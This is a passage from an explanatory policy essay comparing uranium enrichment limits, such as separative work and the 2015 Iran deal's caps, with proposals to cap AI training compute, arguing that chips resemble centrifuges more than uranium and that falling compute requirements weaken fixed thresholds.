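# Where the comparison between uranium enrichment and AI compute breaks down

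## How is uranium enrichment limited, and what does AI training consist of?

Uranium enrichment turns mined uranium into fuel for power stations or, if carried further, into the explosive core of a nuclear weapon. The same machines can do both, so governments have spent decades negotiating over who may own them, how many each owner may run, and how much enriched uranium each may keep. Training an AI model resembles enrichment in outline. To train a model such as the one behind a chatbot, a developer runs thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The total amount of calculation this takes is called the model's training compute.

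Several proposals for limiting the most powerful AI systems borrow from nuclear agreements and treat chips roughly as those agreements treat enrichment machines. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a study of how governments could steer AI through its hardware, includes an appendix on the comparison with uranium. Whether a limit borrowed from enrichment would work for AI training depends on the details of both processes. Enrichment is older and easier to quantify.

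### How a plant enriches uranium

Natural uranium is a mixture of two isotopes, atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons. About 99.3% is uranium-238 and 0.7% is uranium-235. Of the two, only uranium-235 can sustain a nuclear chain reaction by itself, and enrichment raises its share. Most power reactors need 3–5% uranium-235, according to *Uranium Enrichment*, a reference page from the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body. Weapons need about 90%. The usual dividing line between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium is 20%. The physicist John Holdren notes in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, a May 2026 explainer, that a nuclear explosive becomes theoretically possible at about that level, though it would need an impractically large mass of uranium.

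Uranium-235 and uranium-238 behave alike in chemical reactions, so chemistry is almost no help in separating them. They differ in weight by a little over 1%, and a gas centrifuge uses that difference. The plant receives its uranium as uranium hexafluoride (UF6), which turns into a gas at fairly low temperatures. The gas flows into a tall, thin cylinder spinning in a vacuum at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more. The heavier molecules concentrate near the wall, and the lighter ones stay nearer the axis. A slow circulation of gas along the length of the cylinder then carries the lighter molecules to one end and the heavier ones to the other, and pipes draw off both. The incoming gas is called the feed. The stream that leaves slightly richer in uranium-235 is the product, and the poorer stream is the tails.

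A single gas centrifuge enriches uranium only slightly. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) gives a typical separation factor of 1.2 to 1.5, meaning the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 in the product is 1.2 to 1.5 times the ratio in the tails. To get from natural uranium to 90% uranium-235, that ratio has to rise by a factor of more than 1,200. A centrifuge also holds only a few grams of gas at a time and passes on milligrams per second.

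Engineers therefore connect centrifuges in a cascade. Each stage sends its product forward to the next stage and its tails back to the previous one. Adding machines in series raises the enrichment level, and adding them in parallel raises the flow. Even with first-generation machines, 30 to 40 stages are enough to reach weapons grade.

The step from fuel to weapons material can be quick because it takes few stages and the gas clears each in less than an hour. An operator with a cascade built for reactor fuel can feed the finished fuel back in at the start and begin making highly enriched uranium within days, a process Wood and colleagues call batch recycling. They also note that a plant sized to supply one commercial reactor could produce enough highly enriched uranium for dozens of weapons a year, so a plant's civilian purpose is a poor guide to its military potential.

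### Separative work

How much uranium does a given product require? Two facts settle it. The mass of the feed equals the mass of product and tails together, and no uranium-235 disappears along the way. Write F, P and W for the masses of feed, product and tails, and xf, xp and xw for the share of uranium-235 in each. Then

F / P = (xp − xw) / (xf − xw)

Producing one kilogram of uranium enriched to 90% from natural uranium at 0.711%, with tails at 0.3%, requires 0.897 / 0.00411, or about 218 kg, of feed. About 217 kg of that ends up as tails.

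Mass alone does not measure the effort, since a plant that barely changes the composition of a large amount of gas has done little. The industry's measure is the separative work unit, or SWU. The Federation of American Scientists' *Uranium Production* has the formula in terms of masses:

SWU = P·V(xp) + W·V(xw) − F·V(xf)

where V(x) = (2x − 1)·ln(x / (1 − x))

The physicist Paul Dirac derived the value function, V. It is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture gets purer in either direction. An enrichment plant splits its feed into a richer mixture and a poorer one. Separative work is the amount by which the combined value of these two mixtures exceeds the value of the feed.

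In the example, V is about 1.76 for the product, 5.77 for the tails and 4.87 for the feed. Multiplying each by its mass gives 1.8 + 1,253.8 − 1,062.6, or about 193 SWU for one kilogram of weapons-grade uranium. A kilogram of reactor fuel at 3.5% takes 4.3 SWU with the same tails concentration.

Holdren stresses that the number of separative work units (SWU) needed depends only on the masses and concentrations of the material, not on the type of machine. The SWU is easily confused with a unit of energy, but it is not one. According to the World Nuclear Association, the older gaseous-diffusion plants used about 2,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity per SWU, while modern centrifuges use about 50. Machines also differ in how fast they work. European centrifuges produce 40 to 100 SWU per year, while Holdren gives a figure of 0.8 to 1 for Iran's oldest type.

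The operator also chooses how much uranium-235 to leave in the tails. Leaving less saves natural uranium but takes more separative work. Producing a kilogram of uranium enriched to 5% takes 7.9 SWU and 10.4 kg of natural uranium if the tails are at 0.25%, or 8.9 SWU and 9.4 kg if they are at 0.20%. An SWU figure is therefore meaningful only if the tails level is also given.

The formula also shows how the work is divided among the stages of enrichment from natural uranium to weapons grade. The table covers the uranium that goes into one kilogram at 90%, with tails at 0.3% throughout.

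| Enrichment level reached | Uranium needed at that level (kg) | SWU already spent | SWU still to do | Share of work done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 218 | 0 | 192.9 | 0% |
| 3.67% | 26.6 | 123.9 | 69.0 | 64% |
| 20% | 4.6 | 174.5 | 18.5 | 90% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 188.4 | 4.5 | 98% |
| 90% | 1.0 | 192.9 | 0 | 100% |

Enriching uranium to 3.67%, a level suited only to reactor fuel, takes nearly two-thirds of the work needed for a bomb, because the mass to be processed shrinks as enrichment rises. To get from 0.711% to 3.67%, the plant has to process 218 kg of uranium, of which it discards 192 kg. Less than 27 kg then remains to be enriched further, and by 60% only 1.5 kg remains. Different assumptions change the figures slightly but not the pattern. Holdren, who assumes 0.7% feed and a 93% product, finds that 71% of the work is done by 5% enrichment and 97% by 60%.

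Enriched uranium therefore stores the enrichment work already done on it. *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*, a Reuters explainer (Murphy 2026), reports an international estimate that Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% when Israel and the United States began bombing its enrichment plants in June 2025. With further enrichment, that would be enough for ten weapons. Holdren calculates that making this stock took about 55,000 SWU, and that raising all of it to 93% would take only about 1,500 more. He estimates that Iran's total capacity before the strikes was 60,000 to 100,000 SWU a year, so a small surviving fraction of its machines could finish the enrichment.

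This is why an agreement needs to limit uranium stocks as well as centrifuges. If it capped only centrifuges, a state could run its permitted machines for years and stockpile reactor-grade uranium until only the last third of the enrichment work for a large arsenal remained. With a cap on the stock alone, the state could keep little uranium but build an enormous plant, then enrich natural uranium to weapons grade before anyone could respond. The agreement also needs to cap the enrichment level, because a kilogram of uranium at 60% has taken far more enrichment work than a kilogram at 3.67%.

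### The caps in the 2015 Iran deal

Negotiators need a rough idea of how much nuclear material is enough for a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites around the world, uses a measure called the significant quantity. Its safeguards glossary defines this as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. For highly enriched uranium, the amount is 25 kg of uranium-235, or just under 28 kg of uranium at 90% enrichment. For uranium enriched below 20%, it is 75 kg of uranium-235. These figures allow for material lost in processing, and the glossary warns against confusing them with critical masses. Inspectors use the figures for planning, and a skilled bomb designer might need less.

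Breakout time is the shortest time in which a state could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, given the uranium and machines it already has. Turning the material into a working weapon takes additional time, and Holdren cites estimates that range from a month to a year.

Iran agreed to the best-known set of enrichment limits in July 2015, in a deal with six world powers called the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA). The exact terms are in *Annex I*, the deal's nuclear annex, on the website of the European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic arm. For ten years, Iran could enrich uranium with at most 5,060 first-generation centrifuges in at most 30 cascades. For fifteen years, it could not enrich above 3.67% or hold more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at that level, or the equivalent in other chemical forms. It had to dilute any excess or sell it abroad.

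The 300 kg figure includes the weight of the fluorine in the compound. The uranium alone weighs 202.8 kg, according to an IAEA figure cited by the Congressional Research Service. At 3.67% enrichment, that much uranium contains about 7.4 kg of uranium-235. Even if Iran had recovered every gram, it would have had less than a third of a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium, and would have had to make up the rest from natural uranium.

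The deal's limits were meant to keep Iran's breakout time at one year or more, but the annex does not include that time as a term, though people often list it among the deal's caps. When the White House summarised the framework for the deal in April 2015, it described the restrictions on enrichment as a way to ensure that breakout time for ten years. The Congressional Research Service says the agreement "does not explicitly mandate such a timeline". Its report *Iran's Nuclear Program* puts the breakout time before the deal at two to three months. Both estimates appear to assume that Iran would use plants it had declared to inspectors. The report considers secret plants more likely for a breakout attempt, because the IAEA would almost certainly notice an attempt at the declared ones.

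The caps applied to things that an inspector can count or weigh, but the negotiators cared about a length of time, which has to be calculated from them. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later exceeded all of these limits.

### What AI training consists of

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a very long calculation with adjustable numbers called model weights, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. Text or an image goes in as a list of numbers, and the computer multiplies and adds layer by layer to produce a result, such as a probability for each word that might come next. With random weights the output is gibberish, and training is the search for weights that make it useful.

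Training a language model starts with an enormous collection of text, which software splits into tokens (short words or pieces of words). The model receives a passage and computes a probability for each possible next token. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that follows in the text, calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would have improved the prediction, and adjusts all the weights slightly in the right direction. It repeats this with new batches of text, through trillions of tokens. The developer then saves the final weights as a file, which, together with a fairly short program for running it, makes up the trained model.

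Nearly all of this is multiplication and addition, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP is an amount of computation, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, is the speed of a chip, the same distinction as between SWU and SWU per year.

An AI chip is a processor specialised for doing many of these operations at once. Most descend from graphics processors, which researchers began to use for neural networks around 2010–2012. Sastry and colleagues use the term only for high-end data-centre chips, which excludes those in phones and games consoles. Nvidia's H100, a widely used model, has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s, or a million billion operations a second, at the precision common in training. Since newer chips are faster and companies own a mixture, analysts often convert a collection of chips into H100-equivalents,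 the number of H100s that would have the same computing power.

No single chip could train a large model in a reasonable time, so developers link thousands of chips through a fast network into a cluster that works on one job. They divide the text, the weights or both among the chips, which must continually exchange results to keep updating the same model. Sastry and colleagues define a cluster loosely, as any amount of compute that works as a single system, even if its parts are far apart. They add that developers usually concentrate the chips in large data centres, because communicating over distance reduces efficiency.

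The training compute of a run follows from four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that chips achieve in practice. It is always well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. A third to a half is common in large runs. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilisation. Ninety days are about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or roughly 3 × 10^25 FLOP. One chip would need almost 2,500 years to do the same computation. This would be a modest run for the biggest developers today.

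The same total can also be estimated from the model instead of the hardware. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per weight per token of text, so training a model with 300 billion weights on 17 trillion tokens also takes about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Many recent models use only some of their weights on each token, and for those only the weights used count. Because either method gives a single figure, a government can write a rule that applies only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, known as a compute threshold.

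Sastry and colleagues list compute, data, and algorithms as the three technical inputs. Chips process the data, and algorithms determine which operations the chips perform on it. A better algorithm can yield a more capable model from the same number of FLOP. The formula counts the operations performed, regardless of how capable the resulting model is.

After this first stage, called pre-training, a model is good at continuing a text but rather poor at following instructions, so the developer trains it further. This post-training takes several forms. In fine-tuning, the model learns from a smaller, carefully chosen set of examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, human raters or an automatic check score the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Post-training usually needs less compute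 than pre-training, in large part because it starts from the existing weights rather than random ones. The gap in compute has been narrowing since about 2024, as developers have used more reinforcement learning to train models that reason through a problem at length before they answer.

Inference means running a trained model to get answers or actions from it. The weights stay fixed, and the chips run the calculation once for each token of output, using about two FLOP per weight. For the model with 300 billion weights, an answer of a thousand tokens takes about 6 × 10^14 FLOP. One H100 at its peak speed could do that much computation in less than a second, but several chips would have to share the model because it does not fit into the memory of one. Each answer takes little compute compared with training, but a popular service produces a great many answers, and a developer can run many copies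 of a model at once.

Inference can run on the same kind of machine as training, so the 10,000 chips in the example can start serving users the day after the 90-day run ends. Even at a tenth of their peak speed, they would produce about 1.7 million tokens per second, which is more than a million words.

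## Which part of AI development corresponds to which part of enrichment?

Sastry and colleagues' appendix "The Compute-Uranium Analogy" compares the AI chip to uranium in its main text but to a centrifuge in a footnote.

The main text describes two production lines, accompanied by a diagram headed "AI Training is Similar to Uranium Enrichment". Miners extract uranium ore, mills turn it into a concentrate called yellowcake, and enrichment plants turn that into low-enriched or highly enriched uranium. On the AI side, chipmakers turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train a model, which ends up below or above some level of capability. Chips therefore correspond to yellowcake, training to enrichment, and the finished model to enriched uranium. Ten months earlier, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) had already made a similar comparison,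 between inspectors' accounts of a country's uranium and possible accounts of its AI chips.

But chips do not turn into a model. When a training run ends, the same chips are ready for the next job, whereas making one kilogram of weapons-grade uranium uses up 218 kg of natural uranium. Sastry and colleagues concede this in the footnote but leave the diagram unchanged. They write that chips are where the process happens and data is the material that goes through it. A chip is then comparable to a centrifuge, and a data centre to an enrichment plant.

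### Controlling a material or controlling machines

How the parts are matched affects what a limit would achieve. A cap on a material limits how much its owner can ever make from it. The 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride that the 2015 deal allowed Iran contained about 7.4 kg of uranium-235, and Iran could not have extracted more than that from it, however much time or machinery it had.

A cap on machines limits only the rate of work. Iran's 5,060 permitted centrifuges, at 0.8 to 1 SWU a year each, could do 4,000 to 5,000 SWU a year. Over ten years, that is enough to enrich natural uranium to weapons grade for roughly seven to nine bombs, unless a separate cap limits the stockpile. Chips work the same way. The 10,000 H100s that perform 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days would perform about 1.3 × 10^26 in a year and ten times that in a decade, and a developer can save the weights at any point and resume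 training later. A cap on chips therefore determines how long a training run of a given size takes, but unlike a cap on kilograms of material, it doesn't limit how large a run can be.

Centrifuges and chips also come in generations, so a cap on their number has to name the type, as the Iran deal did. If the deal had allowed the same number of modern European centrifuges, they could have done 200,000 to 500,000 SWU a year. For chips, counting in H100-equivalents accounts for the differences between generations.

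People who think of the chip as a material tend to propose tracking it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, sets the goal to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Under its proposal, sellers would apply for licences that identify the chips and their recipients, officers would check that the chips on site match the declared inventory, and chips declared obsolete would go through verified disposal, as nuclear material does.

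*Superintelligence Strategy* uses a slightly different pairing in its diagram, likening the manufacture of chips to enrichment. A finished chip then corresponds to enriched uranium rather than yellowcake. Yellowcake still needs all the separative work required for a bomb, while uranium enriched to 60% needs almost none. A smuggled shipment of chips would therefore be an early warning if chips were like yellowcake, but close to a bomb if they were like highly enriched uranium. Yellowcake is the better match for someone who wants to train a new model, because the expensive step is still to come. Highly enriched uranium is the better match for someone who already has a copy of a dangerous model and needs the chips only to run it.

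If chips correspond to the machines that enrich uranium rather than to the uranium itself, inspectors need to know what the chips are doing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would gather all clusters and the vast majority of AI chips into declared facilities. Inspectors there could monitor how the chips are used or confirm that they are switched off, a check that has no equivalent for uranium.

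Engineers can also build the rule into a machine. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares chips to uranium, but says the comparison fails here because chips are "human-designed products, not inert raw substances". Makers could therefore have chips report their location or stop working without regular authorisation. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), which assessed 20 hardware mechanisms, lists on-chip meters that count FLOP among those that still need research and development.

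*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that AI has no input equivalent to plutonium or enriched uranium, though compute comes closest. That may well be right about materials, but the objection is weaker if chips are compared to enrichment machines, because enrichment limits have never relied on materials alone. The commentary also points to large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China and the likelihood that Chinese firms will catch up with foreign chipmakers. Those points count against the comparison whether chips are treated as materials or machines, because they concern whether governments can keep control of the goods at all.

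### Six pairs

Sastry and colleagues match only the chip, the data centre and the data to parts of enrichment. Agreements and calculations about enrichment also refer to cascades, separative work, enrichment levels and stocks. If the chip corresponds to the centrifuge, each of these has a fairly natural counterpart in AI development.

| Enrichment | AI development | What the pairing gets right | Property on which to test it |
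|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge | AI chip | Both are specialised machines that do a tiny part of a large job and remain usable afterwards. | Whether outsiders can tell dangerous work from ordinary work |
| Cascade | Cluster | One machine achieves almost nothing alone, so operators connect many. | Whether the machines have to be in one place |
| Separative work (SWU) | Training compute (FLOP) | Both are totals that grow with the number of machines, their speed and the time they run. | Whether the same amount of work always brings the same progress |
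| Feed uranium | Training data | Both are what the machines process. | Whether the input is scarce and has to balance with the output |
| Enrichment level | Capability | Both place the product on a scale from harmless to dangerous. | Whether a single measurement can mark the danger line |
| Enriched stockpile | Model weights | Both store work already done, so a new owner can skip it. | Whether the product resists copying and runs out with use |

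A data centre corresponds to an enrichment plant, and a cluster to a cascade. A plant can contain many cascades. The Iran deal allowed up to 30, with about 170 centrifuges in each if Iran used its full allowance. A data centre can likewise contain several clusters, but one cluster can also extend over several data centres. A treaty could therefore regulate either the buildings or the connections between chips. The draft *International Agreement* does both. It defines a cluster as a set of interconnected chips above a small size, and requires clusters to be in monitored buildings.

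Feed uranium and training data are the weakest match. Since no uranium-235 disappears during enrichment, an inspector can weigh the feed, product and tails and check whether any is missing. Training has no equivalent of tails, and a collection of 17 trillion tokens is still complete when the run ends. The developer can use it again for another model or give someone else a copy. The weights don't contain a measurable share of the text, so comparing inputs with outputs would not reveal missing data. Sastry and colleagues class data among the things that are easy to share and hence hard to control, which is why they focus on hardware. An AI agreement could therefore verify little about the data and would have to depend on checks of the hardware and the trained model.

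### Why the comparison appeals to treaty designers

Most comparisons between AI and nuclear technology start from the danger. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. It found that they usually justify the comparison by both technologies' transformative potential, civilian and military uses, and strategic importance, and often by the scale of the possible harm. The comparison between compute and uranium is narrower. It concerns how people make AI models and nuclear weapons, so one can accept it without believing that any AI model is as dangerous as a bomb.

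Matching AI chips to centrifuges has some support even from critics of nuclear comparisons. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, argue that AI and nuclear weapons are more different than alike, mainly because AI development is spread over many firms and countries. But they grant that both depend on a defined process with finite physical inputs, including centrifuges for nuclear weapons and chips for AI.

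Uranium enrichment and large AI training runs are both expensive, so few parties undertake them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects that, if trends continue, the largest training run of 2030 could use tens of millions of H100-equivalents and five gigawatts of electricity, after investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. International rules could then concentrate on five to ten companies. Belfield writes that his proposals would be much less motivating if better algorithms or training spread over many sites made the huge data centres unnecessary.

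Few companies make the specialised machines, and AI may be the easier case to control. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members are exporting states, keeps a control list of goods with both nuclear and ordinary uses. According to figures that Sastry and colleagues cite, each of those goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in the production of AI chips depend on a single company.

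Enrichment and AI development both yield products that people want for civilian purposes, so a treaty designer also needs a precedent for restricting an activity without banning it. Enrichment agreements provide one. The 2015 deal, for example, let Iran continue enriching uranium for reactor fuel, within limits.

Finally, both processes can be measured, which a cap requires. Sastry and colleagues compare a chip's operations per watt to the enrichment level of uranium, but the match is a little off, because the first measures how efficient a machine is and the second how dangerous a material is. A better match for operations per watt would be the separative work that a plant gets from a kilowatt-hour, which is about fifty times higher for centrifuges than for the old diffusion plants. This kind of figure helps to estimate from a facility's electricity supply how much it can do, but not whether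 its product is fit for a power station or a weapon.

Sastry and colleagues find the comparison "encouraging" because governments have "more or less" managed the risks of enrichment for decades. Few states have acquired nuclear weapons, and there has been no nuclear terrorism. They think the controls probably helped, though they acknowledge that North Korea built its arsenal partly through illegal supply networks. But they do not separate the effect of the controls from that of alliances or deterrence. The nuclear record is good evidence that states can run such a system for a long time, but weaker evidence of how much the system prevented.

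### The limits that Sastry and colleagues concede

Besides the misplaced chip, the appendix contains several admissions. One is that enriched uranium has a narrow range of uses, whereas a highly capable model has a great many. The political history is not very reassuring either, because nuclear controls grew over decades, through crises, into a patchwork that states still dispute.

They also point out that chips are not radioactive, so border officials cannot detect them as they can nuclear material, and many inspection methods depend on radiation. This difference is serious if chips are like uranium, but smaller if they are like centrifuges, because a new centrifuge is not radioactive either, and inspectors have had to deal with smuggled centrifuge parts as well as smuggled material. Once centrifuges are running, though, enrichment scatters distinctive particles that inspectors can detect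 at some distance, and Baker sees no obvious counterpart in AI.

The most important admission by Sastry and colleagues is that they see "no obvious parallels" in nuclear proliferation to the public release of a model's weights. The nearest thing they consider is the spread of bomb designs, which are easy to copy. A design has often not been enough to produce a weapon, because its owner still lacks the material. Weights, by contrast, would let a person with moderate expertise skip the huge amount of compute that went into training. In terms of the table, weights are as easy to copy as a design, but like an enriched stockpile, they hold the results of work already done. Sastry and colleagues conclude that governments should act before such models become widely available, since the release of one could undermine controls on chips.

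### How the diagram travelled

Belfield, a co-author of the 2024 study, reproduced the diagram in his own paper on four possible institutions for AI. One is an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA. Another is a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members of the agreement would refuse to export large numbers of advanced chips to countries that do not meet the agency's standards. The diagram appears in his discussion of this agreement, where he calls the analogy "highly suggestive", but he did not reproduce the footnote that compares chips to centrifuges.

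The omission does little harm for an export agreement. The article of the Non-Proliferation Treaty on which Belfield models his proposal restricts exports of both nuclear material and the equipment for processing it, and customs officers can stop shipments of either. The omission matters more for other readers. Hatz, summarising the 2024 study, describes its approach to hardware as "analogous to controlling fissile materials", a version of the comparison that the study had corrected.

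Belfield's own arguments depend on treating the chip as a machine, like a centrifuge, rather than as a material, like uranium. He defends the idea of an inspection agency against the objection that AI is intangible software by replying that governments can monitor and control a training run much as they can centrifuge enrichment. His case for the chips agreement also rests on how quickly chips go out of date. Companies have to keep buying new generations to stay competitive, so a country that loses access soon falls behind. A country that loses access to foreign uranium still has its stockpile of uranium-235, which does not become obsolete.

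## Does training compute measure progress as reliably as separative work?

A cap on training compute is useful only while a given amount of compute produces roughly the same kind of model. A kilogram of weapons-grade uranium takes as much separative work to produce today as it did in 1945, but the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls several-fold every year.

### Why the SWU stays fixed

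Separative work depends only on masses and enrichment levels, so producing a kilogram of uranium enriched to 90% takes 193 SWU (with tails at 0.3%) on any machine. Iran's oldest centrifuges would need 190 to 240 machine-years to do this, and modern European ones would need two to five. A centrifuge that separates twice as fast would halve the time, but the work required would still be 193 SWU.

Operators can use less separative work by leaving more uranium-235 in the tails, but they then need more natural uranium. The formula fixes how much more, and the tradeoff is the same for every operator. A badly piped cascade, which mixes streams of different enrichment, delivers less separative work than its machines could do, but the product still requires the same amount.

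The calculation can also start from the enriched uranium, so Holdren could work out the separative work in Iran's stock of 60% uranium without knowing which machines Iran had used or for how long.

### The same FLOP, different models

Like separative work, a total in FLOP doesn't depend on the machine, but no law of nature connects it to what the finished model can do. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay by Anson Ho for the research group Epoch AI, compares OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, with its gpt-oss-20b, from 2025. The two took about the same compute to train, but the newer model does far better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects.

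A model can be more capable than its predecessor despite using less training compute. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Yet GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, scores 0.56 points higher than GPT-4.5 on the capability scale from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). The best models gain about that much in a year. A compute threshold set between the two models would have covered GPT-4.5 but not the more capable GPT-5.

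Some of the savings in compute come from better algorithms. In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, only part of the network processes each token. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate from earlier work that this halves the compute needed for a given result.

Better data may matter more. Developers used to train on fairly raw web text, but now they filter it heavily and add text written by other models. In distillation, they train one model on the outputs of another, usually larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Like most such figures, the 3% excludes the compute used for the larger model.

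Numerical precision complicates the count. Chips can store a number in 16, 8 or 4 bits, and shorter numbers are less exact but faster to process. A chip usually does about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones, and each counts as one FLOP. A developer who can switch to 8 bits without losing much quality can therefore finish the same run in about half the time. This doesn't change how much training a cap on FLOP allows, but under a cap on chips the developer can use about twice as many FLOP in the same time.

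Post-training can add a lot of capability for little compute. The Epoch AI essay lists estimates that individual techniques improve models as much as using 5 to 30 times more training compute would. For the first reasoning models, the estimate is about 10 times on science and mathematics tests.

Finally, a user can get more out of a finished model by using more compute for inference. Reasoning models often do better when they can work on a problem for longer. An answer of 100,000 tokens takes at least a hundred times as much compute as one of 1,000, while the training compute stays the same. Uranium has no equivalent, because the only way to make 3.67% uranium usable in a bomb is to enrich it further.

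Under a limit on training compute, developers could still reach dangerous capabilities by using more compute for inference. In *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) notes that dangerous amounts of inference might take so much compute that only large clusters, which would already be monitored, could supply it. If less compute is enough, inspectors would have to monitor inference as well as training.

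### How fast the requirement falls

Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI essay is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, counting post-training. His 80% interval runs from twofold to fiftyfold. He based this judgement on a survey of published estimates, which researchers have produced in two main ways.

One way to estimate how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with the least compute at each date, and fit a line. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, an institute that advocates halting the development of more advanced AI, did this for a range of levels. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold on an average that uses the author's own weights for the levels. Few models reach any one level, so each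 line depends on a handful of points and can be badly wrong. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after a rival model, Grok 4, and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. A line through those two models would imply that the compute needed falls by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million, a year.

The other way is a statistical model. Ho and colleagues took 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI, and combined them into their single capability scale. They then needed to know how much capability compute buys when nothing else changes. For this they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a generation differ in size but share the same algorithms and type of data. On average, capability rose by 0.168 points whenever training compute grew by a factor of e (about 2.7). Among the leading models of all companies,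 meanwhile, the capability reached with a fixed amount of compute rose by 0.297 points a year. The yearly saving is then

e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

so after a year a developer could reach the same capability with about a sixth of the compute. The result depends heavily on which models supply the first number. The first two Llama generations give savings of five- and fourfold and the third gives twentyfold, and the full range of uncertainty is from 1 (no saving at all) to 50.

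Policy papers still cite an older estimate of threefold a year, from a 2024 paper that Ho also co-wrote. That paper assumed that all companies had equally good software at any given date. Parker Whitfill, another researcher in the field, has argued that because of this assumption, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than the paper's estimate, or could instead be faster. Ho calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". The newer estimates have problems too, because companies publish very little about the compute they use for post-training and can tune a model to benchmarks in ways that don't carry over to real work.

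Another Epoch AI figure is easy to confuse with these, but it measures the cost of running a model, not training one. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, September 2026) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. A score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, an exam in PhD-level science, cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3 in January 2025 and 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later. Part of such a fall comes from cheaper hardware and part from competition, since companies can charge a premium for a new level of performance only until rivals catch up.

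*The Price of Progress* (2025) tried to separate these effects. It used only open-weight models, which anyone can download and many companies therefore sell access to at competitive prices, and it adjusted for falling hardware prices. Prices fell five- to tenfold a year, of which about threefold was a real saving in computation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled that result with three training-side estimates and got about 2.5-fold. Zhu (2026) found in *The Price of Intelligence* that the price of a completed task has stopped falling because reasoning models use more tokens. So it is largely a coincidence that 13 is close to Ho's 10, and a regulator who set a training threshold by the price index would be using the wrong quantity.

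### Would a cap slow the fall?

All these rates come from years in which developers kept increasing their compute, and some of the savings may depend on that growth. One estimate was that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested this estimate by removing well-known improvements from a small model and measuring how much more compute it then needed. These improvements accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and others, which they took from the literature, added less than another tenfold. That left a factor of at least 220 unexplained.

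Most of the gain seems to come from the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. In small experiments, a Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less for a harder one, so its advantage grows with scale. When Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 2023 levels of compute, the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and data together accounted for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

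A developer held to a fixed amount of compute would miss out on gains of this kind. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case, in which capability stops rising some time after compute does. The model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives a milder result, in which halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks that AI can complete.

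The evidence for this is still thin, though. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, and they extrapolated the curves five orders of magnitude beyond that. Ho points out that capabilities improved in the year before his essay without much growth in training compute, which he attributes mainly to better data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* acknowledges that researchers under a cap might develop algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. A cap would probably slow the fall in the compute requirement but not stop it.

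### A fixed cap after three years

Suppose the compute requirement falls threefold a year, which is towards the low end of Ho's interval. Suppose also that a treaty caps training runs at 10^25 FLOP when the least demanding model that governments want to prevent takes 10^26 FLOP to train. This gives the cap a tenfold margin at the start.

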